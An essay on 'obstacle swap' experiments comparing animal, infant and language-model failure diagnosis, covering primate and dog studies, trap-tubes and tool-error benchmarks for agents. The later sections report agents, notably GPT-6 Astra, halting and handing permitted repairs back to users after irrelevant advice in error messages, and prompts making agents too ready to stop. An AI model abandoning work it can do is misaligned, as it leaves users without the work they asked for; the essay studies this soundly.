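A person who refuses may move differently from one who fails, so the chimpanzees could have been reacting to the movements. In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022), Michael Tomasello, one of the experimenters, describes how the team dealt with this. The experimenter showed unwillingness by staring at the food without giving it, eating it himself, or teasing the chimpanzee with it. The team matched each of these with two kinds of failure in which the food and the experimenter's gaze moved in much the same way. They matched teasing with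 dropping the food on the way, so that it rolled back to the experimenter, and with trying to force it through a hole that was too small.

In *Unwilling or unable?*, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) report that the 12 chimpanzees were generally more patient when the experimenter was trying to feed them than when he teased them, but not every comparison was significant. The chimpanzees begged and protested more when he teased them than when something blocked the food, but not significantly more than when he dropped it. They left sooner when he teased them than when he dropped the food, but not significantly sooner than when something blocked it.

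Human infants make a similar distinction from about nine months. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) found in *Unwilling versus unable* that infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months reached for a toy or looked away more when an adult was unwilling to hand it over than when she was unable to. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

Later experiments found that capuchin monkeys, horses, grey parrots and macaques reacted differently to the two situations, though the capuchin study tested only six animals and the parrot study only three. The capuchins distinguished the situations when a human acted them out, but not in a control condition that used inanimate rods.

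In *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) tested 15 Tonkean macaques and kept the experimenter's movements almost the same in both conditions. She moved a raisin back and forth to a feeding hole five times. In the unwilling condition, the hole was open and she kept the raisin away from the monkey. In the unable condition, a shutter covered the hole and her hand struck it. The macaques spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when she was unwilling and 14% when she was unable. But a monkey has little reason to try to reach through a closed hole, whatever it thinks the experimenter intends. The shutter was also in plain view, so the macaques didn't have to infer the cause of the failure.

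Another weakness is that both teams concluded that their animals understood something about the goal of the person's actions, though the begging results went in opposite directions. The macaques begged less from the unwilling experimenter than from the unable one, on average 1.6 times per trial against 2.4. The chimpanzees had begged more from an unwilling experimenter than from one whose way was blocked. If a difference in either direction counts as success, the test is too easy to pass. Researchers need to predict in advance which response suits which cause.

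Völter and colleagues registered their predictions before testing 48 pet dogs. For 30 seconds, an experimenter offered sausage through a panel but either teased the dog with it, kept dropping it, or pushed it against a blocked hole. As predicted, the dogs spent more time away from the panel when she teased them than when she dropped the food. They stayed away longest when the hole was blocked, although she was trying to feed them then too. Dogs that cared only about her willingness to feed them should have waited patiently in that case as well. It looks more like the dogs were estimating whether any sausage was likely to arrive.

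When the hole was blocked, the dogs also did something close to trying a different remedy. They went more often to the side of the enclosure, where food could have passed through a wire mesh. They may have been looking for another way to get fed, but Völter and colleagues point out that the dogs may also have been following the smell, since the blocked panel let less of it through.

A second experiment with 48 new dogs used two people, one who teased and one who dropped the food. The dogs again waited longer for the clumsy one, but afterwards they showed no preference between the two. Of the dogs, 47% went to the clumsy experimenter first, and they chose the bowl she pointed at in 46% of trials. If the dogs had concluded that she wanted to feed them, they might have favored her a minute later. But both people had also fed the dogs successfully many times between the failures, which may have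 erased any preference.

Völter and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the different waiting times. The dogs may have learned at home what each movement usually leads to, since pet dogs often get to eat what people drop, and people often snatch food away when the dog isn't allowed to have it. In an earlier test of 51 dogs, *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021), the experimenter also said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when dropping food, so those dogs could have reacted to her voice.

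A broader objection applies to all these experiments. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that more experiments of this type would not help, because an animal can learn of a person's intention only through visible behaviour. An animal that makes predictions directly from that behaviour will therefore act just like one that thinks about intentions. Laura Danón notes that this has become known as "the logical problem". In *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020), Povinelli still held that the field was stuck. Tomasello replies that the chimpanzees reacted in similar ways to refusals that looked very different and had only the person's goal in common.

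An obstacle-swap test can leave much of this dispute open. A chimpanzee that works out from someone's movements that no food is coming has diagnosed the block, even if it has no idea that people have intentions. But the chimpanzee may have already learned what each movement usually leads to, as the dogs may have done at home, and that is harder to rule out. Zoo chimpanzees get food from people every day and must have seen keepers drop it and withhold it.

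### The tube with a trap

Physical obstacles avoid some of these problems, since a plastic tube has no face or voice. The best-known task of this kind is the trap-tube, which Völter and Call (2014) describe. Food lies out of reach inside a narrow, clear, horizontal tube that has a hole in the middle with a trap underneath. If the food is to the left of the hole, the animal has to put a stick in at the right-hand end and push the food out to the left. If it pushes from the left, the food falls into the trap.

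Few animals learn to do this. One of four capuchins succeeded in the original study. In later studies, two of five chimpanzees succeeded in one and three of seven in another. Parrots have mostly failed too, according to Rössler and Auersperg's review, *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022).

An animal can also succeed without understanding traps if it learns to put the stick in at the end farther from the food. Tebbich, Seed and colleagues (2007), in *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, mention distance from the food or the trap as a cue that such a rule might use.

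To test whether animals were just following the rule, researchers turned the tube over. This put the trap on top, where nothing could fall into it, so the animal could push the food out from either end. The argument is that an animal that keeps using the far end never understood what the trap did. This resembles the maze in which GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key after the door was gone.

But using the far end of an upside-down tube still gets the food every time, so even an animal that understood traps perfectly would have no reason to stop doing it.

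Silva and Page argued in *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics* (2005) that studies of human adults could help researchers interpret what apes do. Adults make the same errors with the upside-down trap, even though they presumably know that food doesn't fall upwards, which confirms that something is wrong with the test. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues conclude in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (2014) that such errors cannot establish that an animal lacks causal understanding.

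One response was to restore the penalty for mistakes. Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks*, call the usual control "conceptually flawed" and replace it with a tube that has two traps, one on each side of the food. The traps look alike, but only one catches the food, so avoiding anything trap-shaped doesn't help. A bird that chooses the wrong direction loses the food. Seven of eight rooks learned the task quickly.

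A rook could still have learned which trap to avoid from the trap's appearance. The researchers therefore changed the apparatus to test what the birds had learned, and other researchers have done the same with different species.

| Animals | First task | What they carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 7 of 8 solved the tube with two traps | All seven coped with a change in its appearance; only one solved further tubes that shared no single visual feature |
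| New Caledonian crows | 3 of 6 solved the trap-tube | They solved a table with a trap in it, but failed a tube with two holes, one of which had no base and so could not trap anything |
| Great apes | Solved a tube and a table that work on the same principle | No sign that learning one helped with the other |
| Pet dogs | 25 tried a tube with a working trap and a dummy | No sign that earlier experience with objects helped |

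The result for dogs comes from an unusually long experiment reported in *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* (Müller, Riemer and colleagues, 2016). One group of Border Collie puppies got a series of toys that could teach them about gravity, support and connected objects. A second group got toys that required similar pushing and pulling but hid how they worked, and a third got ordinary dog toys. As young adults, the dogs with the instructive toys did no better than the others on four physical problems, including the tube. Müller and colleagues conclude that dogs treat each problem as a new one. They also mention that chimpanzees with experience of a two-trap box did better than others on two later trap tasks. But nobody had assigned those chimpanzees to get the experience, so they may have been better at such tasks to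 begin with.

Six of the seven successful rooks probably relied on what the traps looked like. The seventh is harder to explain, but it is only one bird. It may have understood why food falls, or learned a more general rule about surfaces and gaps. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011) describes how hard these two explanations are to separate. If evolution has prepared animals to notice the visible features that usually matter, such as a gap in a surface, learning about appearances will produce much the same behaviour as knowledge of physics.

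Failures are also hard to interpret, because some of the apes that had seemed not to understand traps were probably just struggling with the stick. Jelbert and colleagues note that apes, most of which had failed the standard tube, did much better when they could pull the food instead of pushing it, and that all of them passed when they didn't need a tool.

Researchers also responded to these problems by trying a different task. In the "Aesop's fable" task, food floats in a tube of water and a bird has to drop in objects until the food is within reach. Jelbert and colleagues gave six New Caledonian crows a series of choices. The birds preferred a tube of water to one of sand, sinking objects to floating ones and solid objects to hollow ones. They did not prefer a narrow tube to a wide one, although the water rises faster in a narrow tube.

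The last problem in the series had a hidden cause. The food floated in a tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes. A pipe hidden under the table joined one of the wide tubes to the middle one, so stones dropped in that tube raised the food and stones dropped in the other did not. The two wide tubes had markings of different colours and shapes. A bird that just repeats whatever brings food closer should learn which colour to use, but a bird that expects a stone to raise the water only in the tube it falls into should be confused and learn more slowly. All four crows that got this far failed, as Eurasian jays had before them.

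That failure may not be a sign of causal understanding, because the birds may have had trouble with two tubes standing so close together. In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014) moved the wide tubes farther apart, gave each its own narrow tube, and found the first evidence that an animal other than a human could solve the problem. But success did not mean that a crow had worked out that there was a pipe. Even among children, most of those who succeeded had learned which tube to use, and only some of the older ones inferred the hidden connection.

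### Designing a fair choice of remedies

The infant experiments avoid several of these difficulties because Gweon and Schulz planned the alternatives as carefully as the failure. They first checked that each infant could pull a cloth to get a toy, and replaced the two who didn't, so every infant in the study knew how to go for the red toy. Infants who asked a parent took 20.5 seconds on average to do so, and those who went for the red toy took 26.6 seconds, which was not a significant difference. If one remedy had been much harder, a preference for the other would have been weak evidence of what the infants thought was wrong. The dogs at the panel, by contrast, could do little except wait, wander off or try the side of the enclosure.

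The two groups of infants also had about the same experience of failing. In the first experiment they pressed the button 3.0 times on average with the green toy and 3.2 times with the yellow one, and played for 89 and 84 seconds. Parents were told only to smile and nod, and a coder who could see only the parent on the video found no difference in how often they encouraged their child to ask for help. If one group had pressed the button without a sound more often than the other, those infants might have turned to a parent out of frustration. Similarly, if one version of a task returns an error once and another returns it five times, a language model may give up sooner in the second because of the repetition, whatever it has concluded about the cause.

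Gweon and Schulz scored each infant's first response, which also kept later trial and error out of the result. In their 2010 paper, 29% of infants with the green toy and 79% of those with the yellow one went for the red toy first. By the end of the session, 79% of the green-toy group and 100% of the yellow-toy group had gone for it, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Many infants with the green toy had asked a parent, got only a smile and a nod, and then went for the red toy.

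## Seven failures behind one error message

In Gweon and Schulz's experiments, infants could not tell from a toy's silence what was wrong. Xu and Wu put language-model agents in a similar position by returning "Operation failed." for seven different causes. Their experiment is incomplete as an obstacle swap, but its reverse test is much cleaner.

### How Xu and Wu staged the failures

The tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model uses simulated tools to carry out a user's requests, such as filling a car's fuel tank, creating a folder, filing a ticket or placing an order. Each request has a reference solution, a list of calls that fulfil it. Xu and Wu ran the reference calls up to a chosen point, replaced the next call with one that fails, and saved the state of every simulated service. A model then took over with the failed call and the error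 text already in its conversation.

The model could make up to eight more calls. It had only the task's tools, with no terminal, clock or browser. A trial counted as a recovery if every service ended the turn in the state that the reference calls would have produced. A model that repaired the failed call but made a mistake later in the same request therefore got no credit. It could still get full credit if it tried several useless remedies before the right one.

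Xu and Wu used 24 scenarios for each of the seven causes, or 168 in all. They combined each scenario with six error texts and five OpenAI models and ran every combination three times, for a total of 15,120 trials. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GPT-6 models: Luna (the smallest), Sol and Astra (the largest). Each recovery rate for a given cause and error text is an average across the five models and covers 360 trials.

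### One notice for every cause

With "Operation failed." as the only message, recovery ranged from 0% to 98%.

| Cause | The failed call | Remedy that works | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | Gives the amount of fuel as text, such as "40 gallons" | Make the call with a number | 83% |
| Missing field | Creates a folder without naming it | Make the call with the name | 86% |
| Wrong tool | Lists files when the task needs a new file | Call the intended tool | 80% |
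| Missing resource | Uses an identifier that doesn't exist, such as -999999 | Make the call with the right identifier | 98% |
| Expired credentials | Correct | Log in again, then repeat the call | 61% |
| Rate limit | Correct | Repeat the call | 59% |
| Missing permission | Correct | Log in again, then repeat the call | 0% |

In the first four rows, the agent can find the fault by looking at its own call. For example, an agent that sent "40 gallons" to a tool that expects a number can see what to change without an error message. Some of these faults were also obvious, such as the value -999999. The calls for missing resources used the identifier "missing_resource", which may explain why agents almost always recovered from them.

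This makes the experiment a partial swap. The notice was the same for all seven causes, but the call before it differed, whereas a complete swap would keep both the same. One agent sees "40 gallons" in its history and another sees a folder without a name, so they can act differently without inferring anything hidden.

The agents seem to have relied on the call rather than the error text. For the four visible faults, recovery under every other error text stayed within four points of recovery under "Operation failed." With a wrong unit, for instance, recovery was between 79% and 83% whether the text gave no information, the true cause, good advice or bad advice. The agents therefore pass the reverse test, which rules out a routine that depends on the wording of the error.

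Recovery does not establish that the agents diagnosed anything, because there were far fewer remedies than causes. For five of the seven causes, the agent succeeds by making the call that the user's request needed. For the other two, it has to log in first. An agent could therefore recover from five causes by ignoring the failure, rereading the request and making the right call, without knowing what had gone wrong.

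A slightly longer script would have recovered from all seven failures by making the intended call and, if it failed, logging in and making the call again. So even a perfect result would not have been evidence of search. The agents evidently didn't follow this script either, since they never recovered from a missing permission.

### Three faults that the call does not show

Expired credentials, a rate limit and a missing permission come closer to a proper swap, because in all three cases the failed call was correct and the notice was the same. The agents could fix both expired credentials and a missing permission by logging in again with the credentials from earlier in the conversation, but they recovered in 61% of trials with the first and 0% with the second.

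Agents with identical histories can act differently only by chance, so something must have distinguished the two situations. The agents may have checked for the cause. Expired credentials left the agent logged out, which another call to the service might have revealed. The agent with the missing permission was still logged in and the service rejected only one tool, so checking the login would have found nothing wrong. If the agents learned the cause this way, their remedy depended on information that wasn't in the notice, which is what an obstacle swap is supposed to detect.

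A cruder explanation fits the numbers about as well. Suppose that an agent repeats a failed call about 60% of the time, whatever the cause:

- Under a rate limit, the repeated call succeeds.
- With expired credentials, the repeated call might return a clearer complaint that nobody is logged in, after which the remedy is obvious.
- With a missing permission, the repeated call fails again and the agent gives up.

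That one habit would produce recovery rates of roughly 60%, 60% and 0%, and the actual rates were 59%, 61% and 0%. Xu and Wu don't report what repeated calls returned or which remedy the agents tried first for each cause, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the recovery rates. They also compared texts within each scenario but did not pair scenarios across causes, so nobody can calculate a pair score.

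The same materials would support a better test. An experimenter could take one correct call, such as filing a ticket, and make it fail from each of the three hidden causes, always after an identical conversation and with the message "Operation failed." The agent would have a tool that reports whether it is logged in and what it is permitted to do. Fixing the missing permission would require an administrator's approval instead of another login, so that it no longer had the same remedy as expired credentials. The experimenter would then record which remedy the agent tried first.

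### Six texts for the same failure

The reverse test is stronger because all six texts continue from the same saved state. In one scenario, the agent's session has expired and its attempt to file a ticket fails. One text is "Operation failed." Another gives the cause: "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." The other four give the cause and add a next step:

- "Please re-authorize to continue." is correct but doesn't name a tool.
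- "Call ticket_login first." is correct and names the tool.
- "Call close_ticket first." is wrong, though the agent can do it.
- "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" is a terminal command, and the agent has no terminal.

These steps reuse wording from real software. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers for the Model Context Protocol. 949 of them included a next step, and about half of those steps were right only if the caller had something the server couldn't check, such as a terminal or a particular login. Many of the servers are thin layers over services built for human programmers, who can open a terminal or change a configuration file when an error message calls for it.

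The texts made a large difference to the three hidden faults.

| Error text | Expired credentials | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| True cause only | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and a correct step that names no tool | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| Cause and a correct step that names the tool | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and a wrong step the agent can take | 81% | 0% | 66% |
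| Cause and a step the agent can't take | 45% | 0% | 8% |

Knowing the cause helped agents recover from expired credentials, as it should if they choose remedies by their likely effect. Adding the terminal command then cut recovery from 82% to 45%, even though the command didn't change the session and the login tool was still on the agent's list. The agents knew how to use the tool, since they usually did when the command was absent. With expired credentials, then, an irrelevant change in the symptom often stopped them from using a remedy they had.

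Telling agents "Call close_ticket first." barely affected recovery, so bad advice in general was not the problem. According to Xu and Wu, agents generally carried out steps that named one of their tools. An agent that tries to close a ticket without being logged in will probably get another error and can still log in afterwards. It gets no such feedback from a terminal command it can't run, and most trials that included the command ended without a repair.

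Some of this may be a sensible guess about unfamiliar software. Of the 67 next steps that Xu and Wu found on credential errors, 62 involved a configuration change, a web page or a terminal command. The server also offered a tool that could make the repair in only 12 of those 62 cases, so an agent that read such a message would usually be right to hand the job to the user. But in the experiment the agent could see the login tool, it had working credentials, and trying them would have taken one call. The command was also strange for this service, since it belongs to a program for connecting to Reddit and the agent was filing a ticket.

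### Why GPT-6 Astra stopped almost every time

GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell to 6% when the error message included the command. The model averaged only 0.6 calls per trial. In 48 of its 68 unrepaired trials, its final message left the repair to the user, for example by asking them to sign in or pointing to the command.

Xu and Wu conclude that the loss was larger for more capable models. A second part of their study gives reason to doubt this for four of the five models. They tested a fix in which GPT-6 Luna deleted all advice from an error message before the agent read it. For these messages, Luna always left exactly the statement of the cause, so the trials with the shortened messages repeat the cause-only condition and show roughly how much the results vary by chance.

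| Model | Cause only | Cause only, repeated | Cause and terminal command |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 89% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 76% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 85% | 57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 75% | 6% |

Two models' results differed by nine or ten points between two sets of trials with identical text. The loss from the command, measured against the original cause-only trials, rises from 18 points for GPT-5.5 to 39 for GPT-6 Sol and 69 for Astra. When the repeated trials are the baseline instead, the first four models all lose between 28 and 32 points, and only Astra stands out. The evidence that Astra behaves differently is strong, but there may be no steady trend across the models.

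Astra didn't stop more often than the others on rate limits either. When the message ended with "Wait before retrying.", Astra recovered in 11% of trials, the highest rate of the five, though all did badly.

OpenAI's description of the model fits what happened with the command. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI also warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, and may pause early if they are unclear. This warning is about files, but an error message can contain similar instructions.

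If that is the explanation, Astra may have seen that it could log in and left the decision to the user. An experimenter could check this by adding the guide's suggested prompt to persist until the user's task is finished. If Astra then logged in despite the command, that would suggest it had stopped earlier because of a default about when to hand work back. If it still stopped, the command more likely kept it from considering the login tool at all. Recovery rates alone can't distinguish these two very different findings about search.

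### When stopping is a reasonable response

A more informative error message made the agents much less likely to recover from a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a service accepts from one user in a given time. With the message "Operation failed." they recovered in 59% of trials. When the message included the true cause, recovery fell to 5%, because most agents ended the turn.

Whether that was a mistake depends on how rate limits work. In Xu and Wu's simulation, the limit had no duration, so an agent that immediately retried a rejected call always got through.

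Real limits usually last longer. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced 429, the code a web server returns after too many requests. In its example, the client has to wait 3,600 seconds before trying again. GitHub, which hosts software projects, advises in *Best practices for using the REST API* waiting as long as the reply specifies, or at least a minute if it gives no time. GitHub may ban a program that keeps sending requests while over the limit.

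The agents had no clock and no way to pause for a minute. They could stop and report the problem, or call again without knowing whether enough time had passed. A human programmer with the same restrictions might well stop. The scoring counted stopping as a failure and rewarded calling again, which a real service might have penalized.

Stopping would also fit goal-sensitive search. An agent that believes another call will fail, or get its user banned, has a good reason not to make one. On this reading, the agents retried when they didn't know the cause and stopped when they learned that retrying probably wouldn't work.

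The other texts make this reading less convincing. Recovery rose to 88% when the message told the agent to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat. Retrying could still be reasonable in that case, since the message called for it and a few seconds may pass while a model writes the call. But recovery was also 66% when the message named the wrong tool, and Xu and Wu note that agents repeated the failed call even then. The wrong advice gave little reason to think that the limit had passed, so an agent that had firmly concluded that more calls were useless should have stopped there too. It seems more likely that the agents took a bare statement of the limit as final, and that almost any instruction to make a call was enough to keep them going.

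The agents were also less cautious when they had less information. They repeated the call far more often after a bare "Operation failed." than after a message that the service had rejected it, even though only the bare message left a risk of placing an order twice. The timed-out order for a spare part carried the same risk.

Stopping at a missing permission is easier to defend. Web servers return a 401 code when a caller's credentials are missing or invalid, and a 403 when they refuse a request the caller isn't allowed to make. Under *HTTP Semantics*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a program that gets a 401 may try again with new credentials, but one that gets a 403 should not automatically repeat the request with the same ones. According to Mozilla's reference page *403 Forbidden*, logging in again after a 403 makes no difference.

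In Xu and Wu's simulation, logging in again with the same credentials lifted the refusal. An agent that knew the usual conventions would have had little reason to expect that. When given only the cause, the agents ended the turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials, both for a missing permission and for a rate limit. They recovered from expired credentials in 82%. This behaviour is close to what the conventions recommend, so a scorer who followed them could give high marks to what Xu and Wu scored as failure.

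Responding correctly to each code would still not be evidence of search, because the conventions appear in many programming guides and a model could have memorised them. In this test the stated cause and the correct response changed together, so a lookup table would do as well as an agent that understood why a refusal differs from an expired session.

The agents did at least consider the cause when interpreting advice. "Please re-authorize to continue." led to recovery in 84% of trials when the credentials had expired, but in only 28% when a permission was missing. Even when the message named the login tool, recovery from a missing permission reached only 53%. The agents may have doubted that a login would help or hesitated to act against a refusal. Other models also distinguish refusals from faults. In *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), all nine models tested without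 added advice tried another route less often after a stated refusal than after a stated fault, by 9 to 50 percentage points.

### Obstacle swaps on ordinary web servers

Ordinary web servers already return the same error for different causes, so experimenters don't have to invent notices like "Operation failed." If a user requests a private resource from GitHub without access, the reply may be "404 Not Found", the same as for a resource that doesn't exist. The IETF standard explicitly allows this so that a server can hide a resource's existence from people who aren't allowed to see it.

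An agent that gets a 404 may therefore have the wrong name or lack access. It should correct a wrong name, but if it lacks access, it should tell the user or ask the owner. GitHub advises developers to rule out a problem with their credentials before they conclude that the resource is missing, so the agent can check its credentials first. But an account with valid credentials may still have no access to a particular project. If the server hides its projects so well that the agent can't tell which cause applies, the agent may have to ask a person.

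Overload can produce another natural swap. Nottingham and Fielding note that a server under attack, or one receiving a very large number of requests from a single party, doesn't have to return a 429 and may do better to drop connections. The agent then sees a lost connection, as it would if its own network had failed briefly. Retrying at once is sensible after a brief network fault, but it adds load to a server that is shedding requests. A status page or a test call to another service could help the agent tell the two causes apart.

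### The same error in a different place

An agent's response can also depend on where the error appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues compared what open models did next after the same tool failure. In one version, the error stayed in the tool's reply. In another, the researchers deleted the failed call and its reply and restated the error in a note attached to the user's request.

When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the error was in the note instead, the same five almost always took the correct action.

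The note could also do harm. When the agent couldn't fix an error, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped calling tools in 95% of cases if the error stayed in the tool's reply. It stopped in only 2% when a note replaced the failed call, even though the note now included advice that retrying wouldn't help and that the model should tell the user. The model stopped every time when the failed call was restored and the same note followed it in a new message.

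Chance doesn't explain these differences, because the models always chose the most likely next word and gave identical results when the researchers reran them. But most of the notes spelled out the right action, so much of the experiment measured whether models follow guidance. Deleting the failed call also removed some evidence.

An obstacle swap has to keep both the wording and the position of the error fixed. If an expired session produces an error in the tool's reply and a closed folder produces the same words in a separate notice, an agent may respond differently to the two errors without having worked out either cause.

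## The same tool error when a retry works and when it cannot

An error message often doesn't show whether the same call would work a second time. An overloaded server may answer a moment later, but one that its owner has shut down never will. If both return the same error, an agent can usually tell them apart by retrying once.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares these two situations using ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools break either briefly or permanently.

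### How ToolMaze breaks a tool

The benchmark has 270 simulated tools for jobs such as looking up prices, converting currencies and booking flights. Zhu and colleagues had language models build each task as a graph of tool calls, with arrows from each call to the calls that need its output, and then turn the graph into a user's request. Because the graph came first, they could list every valid route through it, including the routes that still work when a tool fails.

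Each of the four levels has 100 tasks. Level 1 tasks have a single route, so an agent that permanently loses a tool can only stop and report it. At level 2, one step has a simple substitute. At level 3, the agent has to replace one sequence of tools with another, and level 4 combines several such choices in a longer task.

One tool then fails in one of four ways. The failure is either explicit, with an error message, or silent, with a normal-looking reply that contains something wrong, such as a negative price. It is also either transient, affecting only the first call, or permanent. If a step has several possible tools, only the one the agent tries first fails, so no agent can avoid the failure by a lucky choice.

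The explicit transient and explicit permanent conditions don't form an obstacle swap because they return different text. Zhu and colleagues give an HTTP 404 error as an example of both, but their appendix lists the errors for each condition separately, and no status code appears on both lists. The nine transient errors include "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Too Many Requests", and the twelve permanent ones include "Tool Permanently Removed" and "License Expired Or Invalid".

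An agent can therefore tell the cause from the error message before it retries. As in ImpasseBench, it could do well with a good enough list of messages and how to respond to each.

### Success with brief and lasting errors

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a *failure-aware* one, which included a warning that tools might fail. The table gives success rates for three of them: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. All three are older than the GPT-6 models in Xu and Wu's experiment, so the rates may understate what current agents can do.

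| Model | No failure | Transient error | Permanent error | Transient, failure-aware prompt | Permanent, failure-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 75.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71.25% | 59.75% | 30.0% | 65.25% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75% | 68.0% | 34.75% | 71.25% | 46.75% |

With the ordinary prompt, each model did far worse when the error was permanent. Retrying out of habit could explain this gap, but even a perfectly flexible agent might show one. A transient error takes one extra call to fix, while a permanent one may require the agent to find another way to do the task using several tools. The agent can make mistakes in doing so even if it understood at once that the old tool was gone.

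The results for each level support this explanation, at least in part.

| Level | What a permanent error requires | Claude: transient | Claude: permanent | DeepSeek: transient | DeepSeek: permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop and report | 36% | 6% | 74% | 5% |
| 2 | Use a simple substitute | 57% | 55% | 72% | 68% |
| 3 | Find another sequence of tools | 61% | 23% | 78% | 38% |
| 4 | Find a way through a longer task | 42% | 24% | 48% | 28% |

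The gap almost disappears at level 2, where the repair is easy, so these agents weren't just repeating calls that could not succeed until they ran out of steps. But an agent that always switched tools after an error would also do about equally well in both conditions at this level, since the substitute works whether or not the first tool would have recovered. Success rates don't show what each agent did right after the error, so we can't use them to tell that habit from a considered choice.

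DeepSeek's gap is widest at Level 1, and the scoring may explain much of it. After a permanent error, an agent passes Level 1 only if it halts the whole task. In one example, a model failed because it went on to call later tools. But the ordinary prompt included an instruction to complete every part of the request and nothing about halting, so an agent that reported the broken step and carried on with the rest might have been doing what its user wanted.

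Claude's 36% success rate on transient errors at level 1 is harder to excuse, because it completed 87% of these tasks when nothing failed, and one repeated call would have cleared the error. With the failure-aware prompt its success rate rose to 80%, so it was able to recover. The prompt did not identify the fault, and its only reference to retrying was a passing one in a sample report of an aborted task. Claude seems to have needed a reason to keep going more than help identifying the fault.

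The same prompt, which told the agent to halt if no available tool could do a required step, could also make it too ready to stop. With it, GPT-5.5 recovered from 86% of permanent errors at level 1, where halting was correct. At level 3, where another route existed, it recovered from 5%, down from 11% with the ordinary prompt. An average across levels would hide this difference.

### What recovery rate and recovery cost add

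An agent may get past a failure and then spoil the task with an unrelated mistake, so Zhu and colleagues also report a *recovery rate*. Among runs that met the fault, this is the share in which the agent then made a valid repair. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek recovered from 85% of transient errors and 38% of permanent ones, so later mistakes don't fully explain the gap. But repairing a transient error takes one repeated call, while repairing a permanent one may take several steps, so the recovery rate has the same weakness as the success rate.

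*Recovery cost* is meant to measure wasted effort. If a repair needs two calls and the agent uses four before succeeding, the recovery cost is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. Any run that encounters the fault and fails scores 100%, however few calls it used.

Failed runs account for nearly all of the high costs that Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that agents made many unnecessary calls. At level 3, Claude failed 77 of its 100 runs with a permanent error. Those failures alone would make the average cost 77%, and the reported figure is 77.7%, so the successful runs wasted very little. A failed run has the same cost whether the agent kept making unnecessary calls or stopped at once.

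### The silent failures are closer to a swap

The silent half of ToolMaze comes closer than the explicit half to giving an agent the same failure with different causes. Zhu and colleagues drew the wrong replies for both transient and permanent faults from one list of nine kinds of corruption, such as a confirmed order with no order number. A reply like that doesn't show whether a second call would return something better, so the agent has to retry to find out.

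Few agents reached the point where they needed to retry. With the ordinary prompt, Claude succeeded in about 6% of tasks under either kind of silent fault, and Gemini in 7% under one and 9% under the other. The agents seem to have mostly accepted the bad value.

With the failure-aware prompt, Gemini at level 1 succeeded in 41% of tasks with a transient silent fault and 54% of tasks with a permanent one. Two habits could produce these rates, even if neither works for both kinds of fault. Gemini might have retried and then continued regardless of the result in 41% of runs, which works only for transient faults, and halted at the first odd value in another 54%, which works only for permanent ones. If the two rates added up to more than 100%, some runs would have to include behaviour that works for both, such as retrying once and halting if the value is still wrong. They add up to 95%, so the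 result doesn't show whether any runs included such behaviour.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measured whether agents noticed a failure separately from whether they recovered from it. The study broke one tool call per task in 1,920 trials with six models. Another model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked.

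Agents mentioned a problem at rates within a point of one another for the three explicit errors (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter), although these errors need different repairs. Agents evidently noticed the error message, but this measure doesn't show whether they understood the cause. It also doesn't count agents that noticed a problem but didn't mention it.

Models that reason at length before answering noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than matched models that don't, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. A change of action after a failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked out what had gone wrong.

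### Is diagnosis the main bottleneck?

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Function Calling* that agents fail mainly because they misdiagnose faults. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with faults such as timeouts, dropped arguments, renamed fields and tools that contradict each other. Every task remains solvable, but the best of twelve models solved 51%.

After the first failed call, every model most often retried the same tool, in 44% to 76% of cases. How often a model retried did not predict how well it did. The most successful model retried often, but so did GPT-4o, which solved only 36% of tasks. Tian and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the response fits the fault.

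That is plausible, but the agents retried partly because Tian and colleagues' prompt told them to retry a failed tool or use another available one. A first retry is also weak evidence of what an agent thinks caused the failure, because retrying is often the best way to find the cause.

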